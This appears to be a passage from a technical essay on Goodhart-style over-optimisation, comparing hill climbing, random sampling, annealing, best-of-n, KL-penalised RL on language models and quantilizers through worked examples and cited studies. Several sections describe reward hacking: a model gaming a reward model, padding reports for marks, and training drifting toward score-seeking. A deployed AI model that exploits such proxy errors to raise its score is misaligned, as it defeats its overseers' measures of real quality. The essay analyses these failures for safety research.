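The formula for normally distributed errors helps to explain the reversal. For random solutions, the average V at score u is ku, where k = var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)). Let a climber start at score u₀, where the average V is ku₀, and climb to u. If a fraction r of its gain in U is also a gain in V, it arrives with an average V of ku₀ + r(u − u₀). Compared with a random solution at the same score, its advantage is

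(r − k)(u − u₀).

Climbing therefore does better than sampling when r is greater than k, and worse when r is smaller. At the start of a climb, r is the variance of V's slopes divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error's slopes. This is the formula for k with slopes in place of values.

Suppose the errors vary as much as V does, so that k is ½. If they vary over distances ten times shorter than V does, their slopes are ten times steeper, and r is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A climb from a score of 2 to a score of 8 then ends with an average V of 1.06, while random solutions scoring 8 have an average V of 4. If the errors instead vary over distances ten times longer than V does, r is about 99 per cent and the same climb ends with an average V of 6.94. These figures are rough, because the slopes are no longer typical after a long climb, and at a summit the slopes of V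 and of the error cancel exactly.

A proxy fitted to values at 50 points can have almost any slope between them, which keeps r low. Fitting the gradients raises r directly. This agrees with both of Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen's results, though they didn't measure r.

### Adversarial points and broad basins

Garrabrant's worry draws largely on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered very slightly so that a trained classifier gets them wrong. The usual way to make one is to follow the classifier's gradient, and random alterations of the same size seldom work. In these cases, following the gradient easily leads to an error that random changes would almost never produce.

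One reply to Garrabrant described the kind of error that would have this effect: many narrow spikes, each rising from a broad base. A climber that starts anywhere on a base ends up at the spike's tip, where random samples almost never land. The reply added that the best climbed solution should still beat the best sampled one, because a climber does best on a spike where V is also high. But this holds only if the errors are unrelated to V and about equally large everywhere. A learned proxy tends to have larger errors far from its training data, and a climb may lead there.

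Another reply argued that local search should be safer than random sampling. If rain falls at random over the United States and runs downhill, far more of it reaches the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, even though Death Valley is below sea level, because the Mississippi drains a vast network of land and hardly anything drains into Death Valley. Random sampling would hit equal areas of the two with equal probability. On this view, a working rocket is like the Mississippi, surrounded by many almost-working rockets, each of which a small change could improve. A rocket whose shape spells out a persuasive message to the engineer is more like Death Valley, since small changes would garble the message.

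The reply admitted that rockets are finicky, and that almost-working ones might be rarer than convincing messages. Also, only some exploits are fragile. A copied exam script may earn nothing unless it is complete, but other exploits earn more reward the further they are taken. A slightly padded report may get slightly higher marks than an honest one, and a heavily padded report higher marks again, with each bit of padding raising the mark. Whether an exploit has a broad basin depends on whether a partial version of it earns part of the reward.

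The best support for the basin argument comes from training neural networks. Training is a local search in which U is the network's accuracy on the training data and V is its accuracy on new data. Exploits exist here, because a large network can memorise its training data and learn nothing else. One respondent to Garrabrant, drawing on learning theory, pointed out that the classical measures of a network's flexibility are far too large to explain how well training works. The respondent cited proofs, for networks of up to three layers, that gradient steps can learn a smoother and simpler class of functions than the network could represent in principle. If this holds more widely, then among the many solutions that are good in U, gradient steps favour those that are also good in V. The respondent also called the problem unsolved. Because the conclusion concerns networks and their data, it does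 not carry over to chip layouts or to a search for texts that a reward model scores highly.

### Strength of search

A commenter shared Garrabrant's worry about local search but gave a simpler reason, which is that local search is far more powerful than sampling. If the engineer looks through designs until she approves one, she will end up with a design that only just won her approval. If the system hill-climbs on a model of her approval, it will return a design that the model rates extremely highly, and such a rating is more likely to be an error. The commenter guessed from the success of image classifiers, which have millions of parameters, that gradient methods can apply between thousands and trillions of bits of optimisation. Achieving even 1,000 bits by sampling would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random draws. The commenter would worry about the two procedures equally if the approval model were such a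 poor guide that the engineer still had to look through many designs.

This explanation is compatible with any result from the five-step experiment, because step 5 compares solutions at equal scores and the two methods will seldom reach equal scores in practice.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that the danger comes from designing a system to consider every possible plan and carry out the one that some grader rates highest. Such a system will find plans that fool the grader, and Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader that withstands this. But he does not think that a realistic learner works this way. Training by gradient steps makes small changes to the existing network, so the result depends on the network's current state. A plan with a very high score has no influence on a search that never comes near it.

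A critic replied that picking at random among the best-scoring solutions is a decent first approximation to what training does. He accepted that one can construct exceptions, in which the single best solution lies in a deep, narrow valley and the ordinary optima are of a different kind. Another critic argued that a learner that understands the world well tends to score higher by choosing actions for their score than by simply trying to do the task. Training rewards whatever scores higher, so it should gradually move the learner towards score-seeking, provided that a path of small improvements connects the two ways of working. Turner is right that an unreachable optimum does no harm, but the critics doubt that the worst optima are unreachable.

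### One climb and many

The running example lets us put numbers on this disagreement. Its 10,000 ordinary solutions all score 0, which would give a hill climber nothing to follow. Suppose, then, that their scores differ by tiny amounts and that these differences lead 99 per cent of starting points to the good solutions (U = 8, V = 8) and 1 per cent to the exploit (U = 10, V = −10). A single climb has an expected V of

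0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × (−10) = 7.8.

This is better than random sampling can do with any number of draws. Random sampling's expected V peaks at 7.2, with about 400 draws. With fewer draws, it too often finds only ordinary solutions, and with more, it too often finds the exploit.

With restarts, a single climb that reaches the exploit decides the outcome. If a fraction b of the starting points lead to the exploit, the probability that at least one of n climbs reaches it is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. For b = 0.01 and n = 100, this probability is 63 per cent and the expected V is −3.4. At the same b, the expected V first falls below zero at n = 59.

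If 40 per cent of the starting points lead to the exploit, the expected V is only 0.8 after one climb and falls to −3.5 after a second.

| Search | Chance of returning the exploit | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0.01% | 0.08 |
| Best of 100 random draws | 1% | 4.9 |
| Best of 1,000 random draws | 9% | 6.3 |
| Best of 10,000 random draws | 63% | −3.3 |
| One climb, 1% basin | 1% | 7.8 |
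| Best of 10 climbs, 1% basin | 10% | 6.3 |
| Best of 100 climbs, 1% basin | 63% | −3.4 |
| One climb, 40% basin | 40% | 0.8 |
| Best of 10 climbs, 40% basin | 99% | −9.9 |

With a 1 per cent basin, a single climb behaves as Turner describes. It usually stops short of the highest score, which leaves the user better off. A hundred climbs behave much more like the critic's approximation, because restarting makes hill climbing more like a global search.

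In this example, the answer to Garrabrant's question is that the method makes no difference, because a score of 8 is always worth 8 and a score of 10 is always worth −10. The expected values in the table still range from 7.8 down to −9.9 because the searches reach a score of 10 at very different rates. Comparing methods at equal scores can therefore miss most of what matters to the user.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning on language models

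*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the comparison at a much larger scale, using language models. It compared best-of-n sampling with *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the language model in many small steps so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Reinforcement learning is a local search over the model's settings rather than over individual texts. Like hill climbing, it starts each step where the last one ended.

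Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose "gold" score served as V. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between pairs of texts, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons to serve as U. Then they optimised against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

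They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which describes how far the distribution of a search's outputs has moved from its starting distribution. A post by OpenAI on measuring Goodhart's law gives a simple case. If a search draws texts until one falls in some chosen set, the KL divergence is −log p, where p is the chance that a single draw falls in the set. Accepting only the top 1 per cent thus costs 4.6 *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n the formula is

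KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 3.6 nats for n = 100 and only 10 nats for n = 60,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the reward model. In both formulas, α determines the initial benefit and β determines the damage that builds up later. Over-optimisation begins where the derivative is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gold score returns to its starting level when d reaches twice that value for best-of-n and about 2.7 times that value for reinforcement learning.

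For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to taking the best of about 1,400 texts. Losing the whole gain would take the best of about 200 billion, more than almost anyone could generate. The number is this large because the KL divergence grows very slowly with the number of samples.

The formulas are curve fits with no theory behind them. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they checked it up to n = 60,000. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

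Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare methods. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting U or V, while a tiny, well-targeted change can affect them a lot.

Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike. At first, best-of-n sampling had a higher gold score than reinforcement learning at the same proxy score. Later, reinforcement learning overtook it and reached a higher peak gold score.

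This is the closest large-scale answer to Garrabrant's question, and it gives little support to the idea that local search is inherently worse. However, Gao and colleagues compared average scores over all of a search's outputs, whereas step 5 of Garrabrant's experiment compares individual solutions within one band. Two searches with the same average U can have very different shares of extreme scores.

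Gao and colleagues also tested whether a stronger starting model exploits the proxy more. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started at a higher level. But the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both. This is slight evidence against the view that more capable searchers do more damage, since only two model sizes were compared. Gao and colleagues caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

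Another limitation is that the gold model was a reward model much like the proxies, so some of the mistakes it shares with them would count as true value. The results also can't reveal any gap between its scores and what people want.

### Later work on the amount of data

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer and larger models and asked how the results depend on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons led to better gold scores and less over-optimisation, but they had no clean formula for the relationship.

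The new theory begins with an upper limit. Suppose the true values of random responses are normal with standard deviation σ, and a search may move at most K nats from the starting distribution. A general inequality for the KL divergence says that, for any positive number t, the average gain in V is at most

K/t + tσ²/2.

This limit is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). The improvement is therefore at most 2 standard deviations when K is 2 nats, and at most 4 when K is 8 nats. Because of the square root, the gold score rises roughly in proportion to d at first.

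The amount of comparison data also limits the gain from search. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which only some fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The data provide no information about other responses, so a search can do no better than choose the best relevant one. Its gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With p = ½, this limit is 3.6 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.0 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 40 per cent.

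Whichever limit is lower applies, so optimisation much beyond log(pM) nats brings no further benefit. In the theory, V levels off there rather than falling. The proof uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its average true value given the comparisons. With such a proxy, the expected U and expected V of any search are equal, so a shortage of data alone cannot cause over-optimisation. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from differences between a trained reward model and this ideal proxy.

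To test how the peak gold score depends on the amount of training data, M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best gold score reached with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M, 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The data for this proxy don't clearly distinguish √(log M) from log M, and log M fitted slightly better when the labels contained random mistakes. For the two larger proxies, trained on labels without mistakes, √(log M) fitted significantly better than the alternatives.

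Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-n with a method that weights each response in proportion to exp(U/T), the formula of the Boltzmann distribution. They present this as an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but it only reweights responses that the original model had already produced, so neither it nor best-of-n climbs step by step to new ones. The results confirm and extend what Gao and colleagues found about sampling. They offer little evidence on how climbing compares with sampling, and Aouad and colleagues leave actual training of the language model to future work.

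They also cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without an explicit score.

### How long a climb can take

The basin calculations assume that every climb reaches its summit. In practice, a climb may run out of time, and some ascents are astronomically long.

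Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026), in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, study scores that are sums of terms, each depending on one or two yes-or-no variables. Each move flips one variable. A graph describes the problem's structure, with a line between any two variables that share a term. For several kinds of graph, these and earlier researchers have worked out how many steps an ascent can take in the worst case, depending on the route.

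| Graph of n variables | Longest ascent | Steepest ascent | Shortest ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lines | n | n | n |
| Tree | n(n + 1)/2 | of order n² | n |
| Shallow graphs (treedepth up to 3) | exponential | at least of order n² | at most 3n − 1 |
| Narrow, chain-like graphs (pathwidth up to 3) | exponential | exponential | exponential |

The shallow graphs include a windmill, in which many triangles share one central variable. Cohen and colleagues add the triangles two at a time. The longest ascent takes 11 steps with one pair, 31 with two and 71 with three, so each added pair more than doubles it. With 20 pairs, the graph has 81 variables and an ascent can take 10,485,751 steps to reach a summit, although from any starting point some summit can be reached in at most 242 steps.

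These are worst cases. The weights in the windmill grow by a factor of 11 with each pair, and few practical scores would have weights that grow this way. Still, computer scientists don't expect any efficient method, local or otherwise, to find even a local optimum of every score of this type.

Brânzei, Panageas and Paparas (2026), in *The Query Complexity of Local Search in Rounds on General Graphs*, study searches that score many solutions at once in a fixed number of rounds, instead of climbing one step at a time. Their upper bound on the number of scores needed includes the factor n^(1/t), where n is the number of solutions and t is the number of rounds. For a million solutions, this factor is 1,000 with two rounds and 100 with three, though the bound also includes a factor for the shape of the neighbourhoods. A local optimum found this way may not be the one that a climb from a random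 start would reach, so the argument from broad basins doesn't apply to it.

Long ascents can keep a search from reaching an exploit, but only by accident, since they can equally keep it from reaching a good solution. None of these results gives a reason to expect exploits to take longer to reach than good solutions. The protection also depends on the rule for choosing steps. If an exploit is at the top of a landscape where steepest climbing takes exponentially long, an engineer who starts picking improving neighbours at random, only to make the search faster, may reach the exploit for the first time. Switching to simulated annealing could have the same effect, since Vazquez Alferez proves that it is fast on the single-summit landscapes where steepest climbing can take too long.

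## Searching at a fixed temperature

Unlike a hill climber, an annealer held at a constant temperature never stops. The user has to break off the run at some point and take whatever solution the annealer then holds, so what matters is how much of its time it spends at each solution. In the long run these shares follow the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a solution x is

p(x) = exp(U(x)/T) / Z.

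Here Z is the sum of exp(U/T) over all solutions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### Where the distribution comes from

If many annealers are already spread over the solutions in these proportions, their moves leave the proportions unchanged. For two neighbours x and y, where y scores higher by d, an annealer at x proposes y with some probability g and always accepts. An annealer at y proposes x with the same probability g and accepts with probability exp(−d/T). But there are exp(d/T) times as many annealers at y as at x, so equal numbers cross in each direction. If a series of moves connects every solution to every other, the annealers end up in these proportions wherever they start.

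The argument holds only if g is the same in both directions. This is true on a chip because every placement has the same number of neighbours. If some solutions have more neighbours than others, an annealer that picks a neighbour at random visits the well-connected solutions too often, by a factor proportional to their number of neighbours, unless its designer corrects the acceptance rule.

A second derivation has more to do with proxies. The *entropy* of a distribution, S = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measures how widely it spreads the probability. It is zero when one solution has all of it and ln N when N solutions share it equally. Now look for the distribution that maximises

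E[U] + T·S.

Write q for the Boltzmann distribution. By its definition, U(x) = T ln q(x) + T ln Z. Substituting this for U gives

E[U] + T·S = T ln Z − T · Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The last sum is the KL divergence of p from q, which is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the Boltzmann distribution is the only maximiser. At temperature T, one nat of entropy counts as much as T points of score.

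Chancellor, Szoke and colleagues (2015) draw a practical lesson from this in *Maximum-Entropy Inference with a Programmable Annealer*. Among distributions with the same average score, the Boltzmann distribution has the most entropy, and they treat entropy as robustness to uncertainty. This is reasonable if we know nothing about where the proxy's errors are. But entropy doesn't distinguish solutions that exploit those errors from harmless ones, so spreading out the probability helps only if there are enough harmless solutions to spread it over.

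### The running example at five temperatures

In the running example, the total weight of each kind of solution is the number of such solutions times exp(U/T). At T = 1, the 100 good solutions together weigh about 298,000, the exploit about 22,000, and the 10,000 ordinary solutions 10,000. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probability of each kind.

| Temperature | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Expected U | Expected V |
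|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 64.1% | 35.0% | 1.0% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3.0% | 90.3% | 6.7% | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.434 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 9.9 | −9.4 |

Expected U rises all the way down the table. Expected V peaks at almost 6.6 when T is about 1.03 and is negative below T = 0.456, so searching at any temperature below the peak is over-optimisation. Best-of-n sampling reaches a higher expected V, 7.2, with about 400 draws, so even here this kind of noise isn't the best available defence. Finding the peak also required knowing V.

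A group of n solutions that share a score U has a total weight of n·exp(U/T) = exp((U + T ln n)/T), the same weight as a single solution with an adjusted score of U + T ln n. The number of solutions therefore matters more, relative to their score, as the temperature rises. The adjusted score is 9.2T for the ordinary solutions, 8 + 4.6T for the good ones, and 10 at every temperature for the exploit. The ordinary solutions have the highest adjusted score above T = 1.74, the good ones between 1.74 and 0.434, and the exploit below 0.434.

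The lower end of that middle range is the temperature at which the good solutions and the exploit have the same total weight. It equals the gap in score divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their numbers, which here is 2/ln 100. If there were 10 copies of the exploit, this temperature would rise to 2/ln 10, or 0.87, and the highest expected V across all temperatures would fall to 2.3.

With 100 copies there is no crossing, because the exploits are as numerous as the good solutions and score higher, so they outweigh them at every temperature. Expected V rises with temperature, from −7.8 at T = 1 to −3.5 at T = 2, but it reaches only −0.02 as the temperature goes to infinity and the search becomes a random draw. It rises because the search picks ordinary solutions, which are worth nothing, more often. Even 80 copies keep expected V below zero at every finite temperature, because 80 exploits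 worth −10 cancel 100 good solutions worth 8 in a random draw, and any finite temperature favors the higher-scoring exploits.

A single exploit can have the same effect if its score is high enough. If it scored 20 instead of 10, its share would overtake that of the ordinary solutions at about T = 2.2, and the good solutions would never have the largest share. The highest expected V would be 0.4.

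Noise therefore protects the user only when exploits are few compared with good solutions and don't score far above them. Real exploits may not always be few. Suppose a good design must get ten yes-or-no choices right, while some trick inflates the score whatever those choices are. The trick then comes in 1,024 versions for each version of the good design. By contrast, a warm annealer will spend little time at an exploit that needs a precise and unlikely combination of features.

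All these figures describe long-run behavior, which a real search may never reach. At T = 0.25, an annealer among the good solutions accepts the drop of 4 that leads out of their region about once in nine million attempts. A search whose temperature is falling is even less likely to reach the proportions in the table.

### Errors smaller than the temperature

Temperature is more dependable against small errors. An error of δ in a solution's score multiplies its weight by exp(δ/T). An error of 0.1 raises the weight by 11 per cent at T = 1 and multiplies it by 2.7 at T = 0.1. If no error exceeds ε in either direction, no solution's probability can change by more than a factor of exp(2ε/T), which is 1.22 for ε = 0.1 and T = 1. But the exploit's error of 20 multiplies its weight by 485 million at T = 1.

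Even small errors bias the samples. Chancellor, Crowley and colleagues (2022), in *Error measurements for a quantum annealer using the one-dimensional Ising model*, ran a D-Wave device on a chain of spins with its two ends forced to point in opposite directions. The chain has to switch direction somewhere, and every position for the switch is equally good, so a perfect thermal sampler would return all of them equally often. On average over many chains, the device favoured positions towards the ends, because slight stray fields acted on the individual spins and their effects added up along the chain. In the theory for a hot, short chain, this bias grows with the square of the error divided by the temperature. Each answer was still a good one, and the errors only changed how often it came up.

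Some problems, such as the spin glasses that Albash and colleagues studied, have many solutions with nearly equal scores. Errors in the proxy can then determine which solution scores best, and a search that only seeks the best score will favor that solution. A warm search hardly depends on which solution ranks first, and for one type of problem theory gives the temperature that makes the best use of this insensitivity.

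### The Nishimori temperature

The problem comes from error-correcting codes. A sender writes each bit of a message as a spin, +1 or −1, and transmits the spins together with the products of many pairs of them. The products let the receiver correct errors. Suppose the channel adds independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation γ to each transmitted value.

If the true value was s, the chance of receiving r is proportional to exp(−(r − s)²/2γ²). Since s is either +1 or −1, s² is always 1, and the only part of this expression that depends on s is exp(rs/γ²). Multiplying over everything received gives exp(U/γ²), where U is the sum of all the products rs. This U is a proxy objective: it scores a candidate message by its agreement with the corrupted values, where V would use the correct ones. If all messages were equally likely to begin with, the probability of each message given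 what arrived is therefore the Boltzmann distribution at

T = γ².

Physicists call this the *Nishimori temperature*, after Hidetoshi Nishimori. At this temperature the sampler does exact statistical inference, and the noise in the search matches the noise in the score.

The message with the highest U is the most probable one, but a receiver who wants as few wrong bits as possible does better to sample many messages at the Nishimori temperature and take the majority value of each bit. For example, suppose the received values leave only three possible three-bit messages: + + + with a probability of 40 per cent, and − − + and − + − with 30 per cent each. The most probable message, + + +, has 1.2 wrong bits on average. The bit-by-bit majority, − + +, has exactly one wrong bit whichever message was sent.

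Nishimura, Nishimori and colleagues (2016), in *Retrieving the ground state of spin glasses using thermal noise*, asked whether this carries over to problems that are irregular even without noise. They drew couplings at random with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, added noise with standard deviation γ, and sampled from the noisy problem at various temperatures. They took the sign of each spin's average value and compared the resulting spins with the true optimum. The *overlap* between the two is 1 if every spin agrees and 0 if half of them do. They tested a ladder of 100,000 spins and a stack of ladders with 10,000 spins, with σ between 1 and 3 and γ between 0.1 and 2.

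The overlap peaked above zero temperature for every combination tested. The best temperature was no longer γ² and depended on how the spins were connected. In an approximate theory where every spin interacts with every other, it is σ² + γ². For σ = 1 and γ = 0.5 that is 1.25, five times the Nishimori temperature. The formula agreed fairly well with the simulations when σ was small and γ large, but it can't be right in general, because it gives a temperature above zero even when γ is zero and the proxy is perfect.

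Their intuitive explanation is that the true optimum still exists in the disturbed problem but no longer has the lowest energy, so some thermal energy makes the search more likely to find it. They add that this explanation must be incomplete, since the true optimum is only one of very many states at that energy.

They also estimated the best temperature for a D-Wave device. For uniform couplings and control errors of 10 per cent, the estimate was about 2 millikelvin, while the device ran at about 20 millikelvin. Irregular couplings would raise the estimate, so whether the device was too warm depends on the problem.

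Chancellor and colleagues had tried the method on such a chip. In their version the channel flips each transmitted value with probability p, which gives a Nishimori temperature of 2/ln((1 − p)/p). This is 0.91 when p is 10 per cent and 2.36 when p is 30 per cent, so the search should be warmer when the score is noisier. They couldn't adjust the chip's temperature, so they scaled the energies instead, since only the ratio of energy to temperature matters. They repeated each anneal many times and took the majority value of each spin.

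For messages of eight bits, voting at the warmer settings made more errors than the lowest-energy answer when the channel was clean, and fewer when it was noisy. At a cooler setting, voting did better throughout. But Chancellor and colleagues report that voting never reduced errors by more than 10 per cent. With messages of 128 bits, the advantage was larger at one setting. They attribute this partly to the richer set of arrangements that a larger system can visit.

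The gain in these results comes from the vote, so they are weaker evidence about annealing on a bad proxy than they seem. In the three-bit case, a single message drawn at random from the distribution has 1.32 wrong bits on average, which is worse than the most probable message. An engineer who runs one warm search and takes its current solution when it stops is using a single draw, without the benefit of the vote.

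The vote also favors arrangements close to the true optimum, which aren't necessarily good solutions. In the three-bit case, the winner of the vote, − + +, was not one of the possible messages. That may be acceptable for a message, since a text with one wrong letter is nearly as good as the right text. But a delivery route put together from the most popular choice at each stop may not be a valid route. Nishimura and colleagues raise the same concern about energy, since one arrangement can agree with the true optimum in more spins than another and still have a higher energy.

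Finally, the theory assumes many small, independent errors of a known size. It doesn't cover exploits with one large error, and knowing γ doesn't help against them.

### Keeping the best solution

The vote uses every sample. For small, rough problems, Kirkpatrick suggested recording the best solution found so far, but this keeps only the sample most likely to exploit errors in the proxy.

At T = 1 in the running example, the exploit holds 6.7 per cent of the probability. If the user takes whatever solution the annealer holds when the run ends, there is a 6.7 per cent chance of getting the exploit and the expected V is 6.6. If the annealer instead returns the highest-scoring of 100 independent samples, the chance that the exploit is among them is

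1 − (1 − 0.0667)¹⁰⁰ = 99.9 per cent.

The expected V is then about −10. The search has changed only in which of the visited solutions it returns. With ten samples, the expected V already falls to −1. A higher temperature only delays the damage. At T = 2, 100 samples include the exploit 62 per cent of the time, and the expected V is −3.1.

A search that records the best-scoring solution it has visited is best-of-n sampling with draws from the Boltzmann distribution. At T = 1 the exploit is 674 times as likely as in a random draw, so 100 samples are about as likely to find it as 67,000 random draws. Successive solutions in a real run resemble one another, so it takes many steps to get the equivalent of one independent sample. But runs are often many thousands of steps long, and the search only has to visit the exploit once to record it.

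An engineer who relies on temperature for protection should therefore return the last solution, or one picked at random from the later part of the run.

### The KL penalty in language-model training

Developers who train a language model against a reward model face a similar choice between a high score and a wide spread. They usually maximise

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this training, π the model after it, and β a number they choose. The penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

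This is the annealer's problem with a different starting point. If the starting distribution gives N solutions equal probability, the KL divergence from it is ln N − S. Subtracting T times this divergence is then the same as adding T·S, apart from a constant, so β is a temperature. With an unequal starting distribution, the same algebra gives an optimum in which

π(x) is proportional to π₀(x)·exp(U(x)/β).

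In the running example, the KL divergence from a uniform start is 1.0 nats at T = 2, 4.4 at T = 1 and 8.9 at T = 0.25, and expected V peaks at about 4.3. The condition that exploits be few generalizes here to the condition that their total probability under the original model be low, so one exploit is as dangerous as a hundred that are each a hundredth as likely.

Whether some β is large enough to keep the model safe depends on the tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, there are models with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. The construction is simple. Choose a very high threshold t and a constant c, and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t. Those outputs alone then add at least c to the average score. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

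(c/t) · ln((c/t) / P(U > t)).

Suppose the original model exceeds a score x with probability 1/x³. For c = 10 and t = 1,000, the new model scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15 nats. For t = 100,000, the average score still rises by at least 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. A model built this way behaves almost exactly like the original, except that it occasionally produces something with an enormous score. If V is light-tailed, such a small divergence can't change its average by much. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, the divergence for t = 1,000 would be about 5,000 nats.

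When scores are heavy-tailed, the normalizing constant Z, which is the sum of π₀(x)·exp(U(x)/β), is infinite at every temperature β, so no Boltzmann distribution exists. A finite set of solutions always has one, but a single extreme score can dominate it. With the same 1/x³ tail, the highest of a million scores is around 100. At β = 7, the solution with that score holds about half of all the probability, while a solution at the 99th percentile is only 1.6 times as likely as a median one. Any temperature high enough to keep the extreme score from dominating is too high for the other scores to guide the search.

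The result for light-tailed errors under selection by threshold also holds here. If the errors and V are both light-tailed, the average V of the best model grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With a fixed β, they think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow, in which case V may rise too. They are more pessimistic about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. They imagine a model with three settings: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it games the reward, and how extreme the gaming is. Making the rare gaming more extreme raises the score a great deal. Once the score is large, the model loses the least score by giving up some quality to stay within the limit, because gaming less often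 would lower the score more. This argument is informal and unproven, but it explains how a model could end up using its allowed divergence for exploits.

The search for high-scoring strings suggests that the KL penalty works against at least some exploits. The best string scored about 1.9 points above ordinary output, but the chat model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that produced this string 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and gain only 0.02 points of average score. Under the Boltzmann formula, the string would compete with ordinary output only if β were below about 0.0014. The string was therefore the dangerous kind of exploit for a hill climber that works directly on text, but it was practically out of reach for a language model with a KL penalty.

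The same work does not settle why Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in reward models, since light-tailed, independent errors should not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think it occurs because the errors depend on the text's true quality, since text with a large error may also have features that make it bad. They also say that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails, or that better searches may find heavy tails in the models they tested. If dependence is the explanation, measuring the tails of U alone cannot show that a KL penalty is safe.

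### Quantilizers

The Boltzmann distribution weights each solution by its score, so a single solution with an extreme score can take most of the probability. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which uses the score only to rank solutions. It starts from a base distribution that its user trusts, keeps only the top fraction f by proxy score (the top 1 per cent if f = 0.01), and draws at random from what remains.

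The guarantee that comes with this takes one line to prove. Let c be the average overestimate of V by U under the base distribution. A quantilizer never makes any solution more than 1/f times as likely as before, so its average overestimate is at most

c/f.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to picking from a heap of apples with a rotten one in it. Someone who picks at random from a large enough heap is likely to get a good apple, even if they can't be sure that any particular apple is good. The bound is exact in the worst case, when all the overestimation lies within the top fraction.

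The running example is such a case. The average overestimate over the whole space is about 0.002. The top 1 per cent consists of the 100 good solutions and the exploit, so the quantilizer returns the exploit one time in 101. Its average overestimate is 0.2, which equals c/f, and its expected V is 7.8, well above the 6.6 achieved at the best temperature.

The methods differ because Boltzmann sampling limits the KL divergence from the base, while quantilizing in effect limits the largest increase in any one solution's probability. No distribution with the same divergence has a higher expected score than Boltzmann's. But the divergence is an average over the whole distribution, so a solution whose probability has grown enormously adds little to it if that probability is still small. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, reports that quantilizing is optimal among strategies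 with the same guaranteed limit on cost, which in effect limits that increase.

At T = 1, the annealer makes the exploit 674 times as likely as in the base distribution, compared with 100 times for the quantilizer. The annealer's factor depends on the exploit's score. If the exploit scored 20, the annealer at T = 1 would return it 99.9 per cent of the time, and the expected V would be about −10. The quantilizer would still return it one time in 101, because the exploit already ranks first and a higher score wouldn't change its rank.

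A local search can approximate this by accepting every move that keeps U above a fixed threshold and refusing all others. If every solution has the same number of neighbours, the search then visits each solution it can reach equally often. However, it may not reach every solution above a high threshold, because those solutions may form separate groups with no accepted moves between them.

Like an annealer, a quantilizer works well only if there are few exploits. If the example has 100 exploits, they fill nearly all of the top 1 per cent, and the expected V is −9.6. The choice of f also matters. With one exploit, expected V is 0.8 for the top 10 per cent, 7.8 for the top 1 per cent, 6.2 for the top 0.1 per cent and −9.8 for the top 0.01 per cent. Demski and Garrabrant describe f as a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, until it fails, possibly suddenly. They also ask where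 the trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate c.

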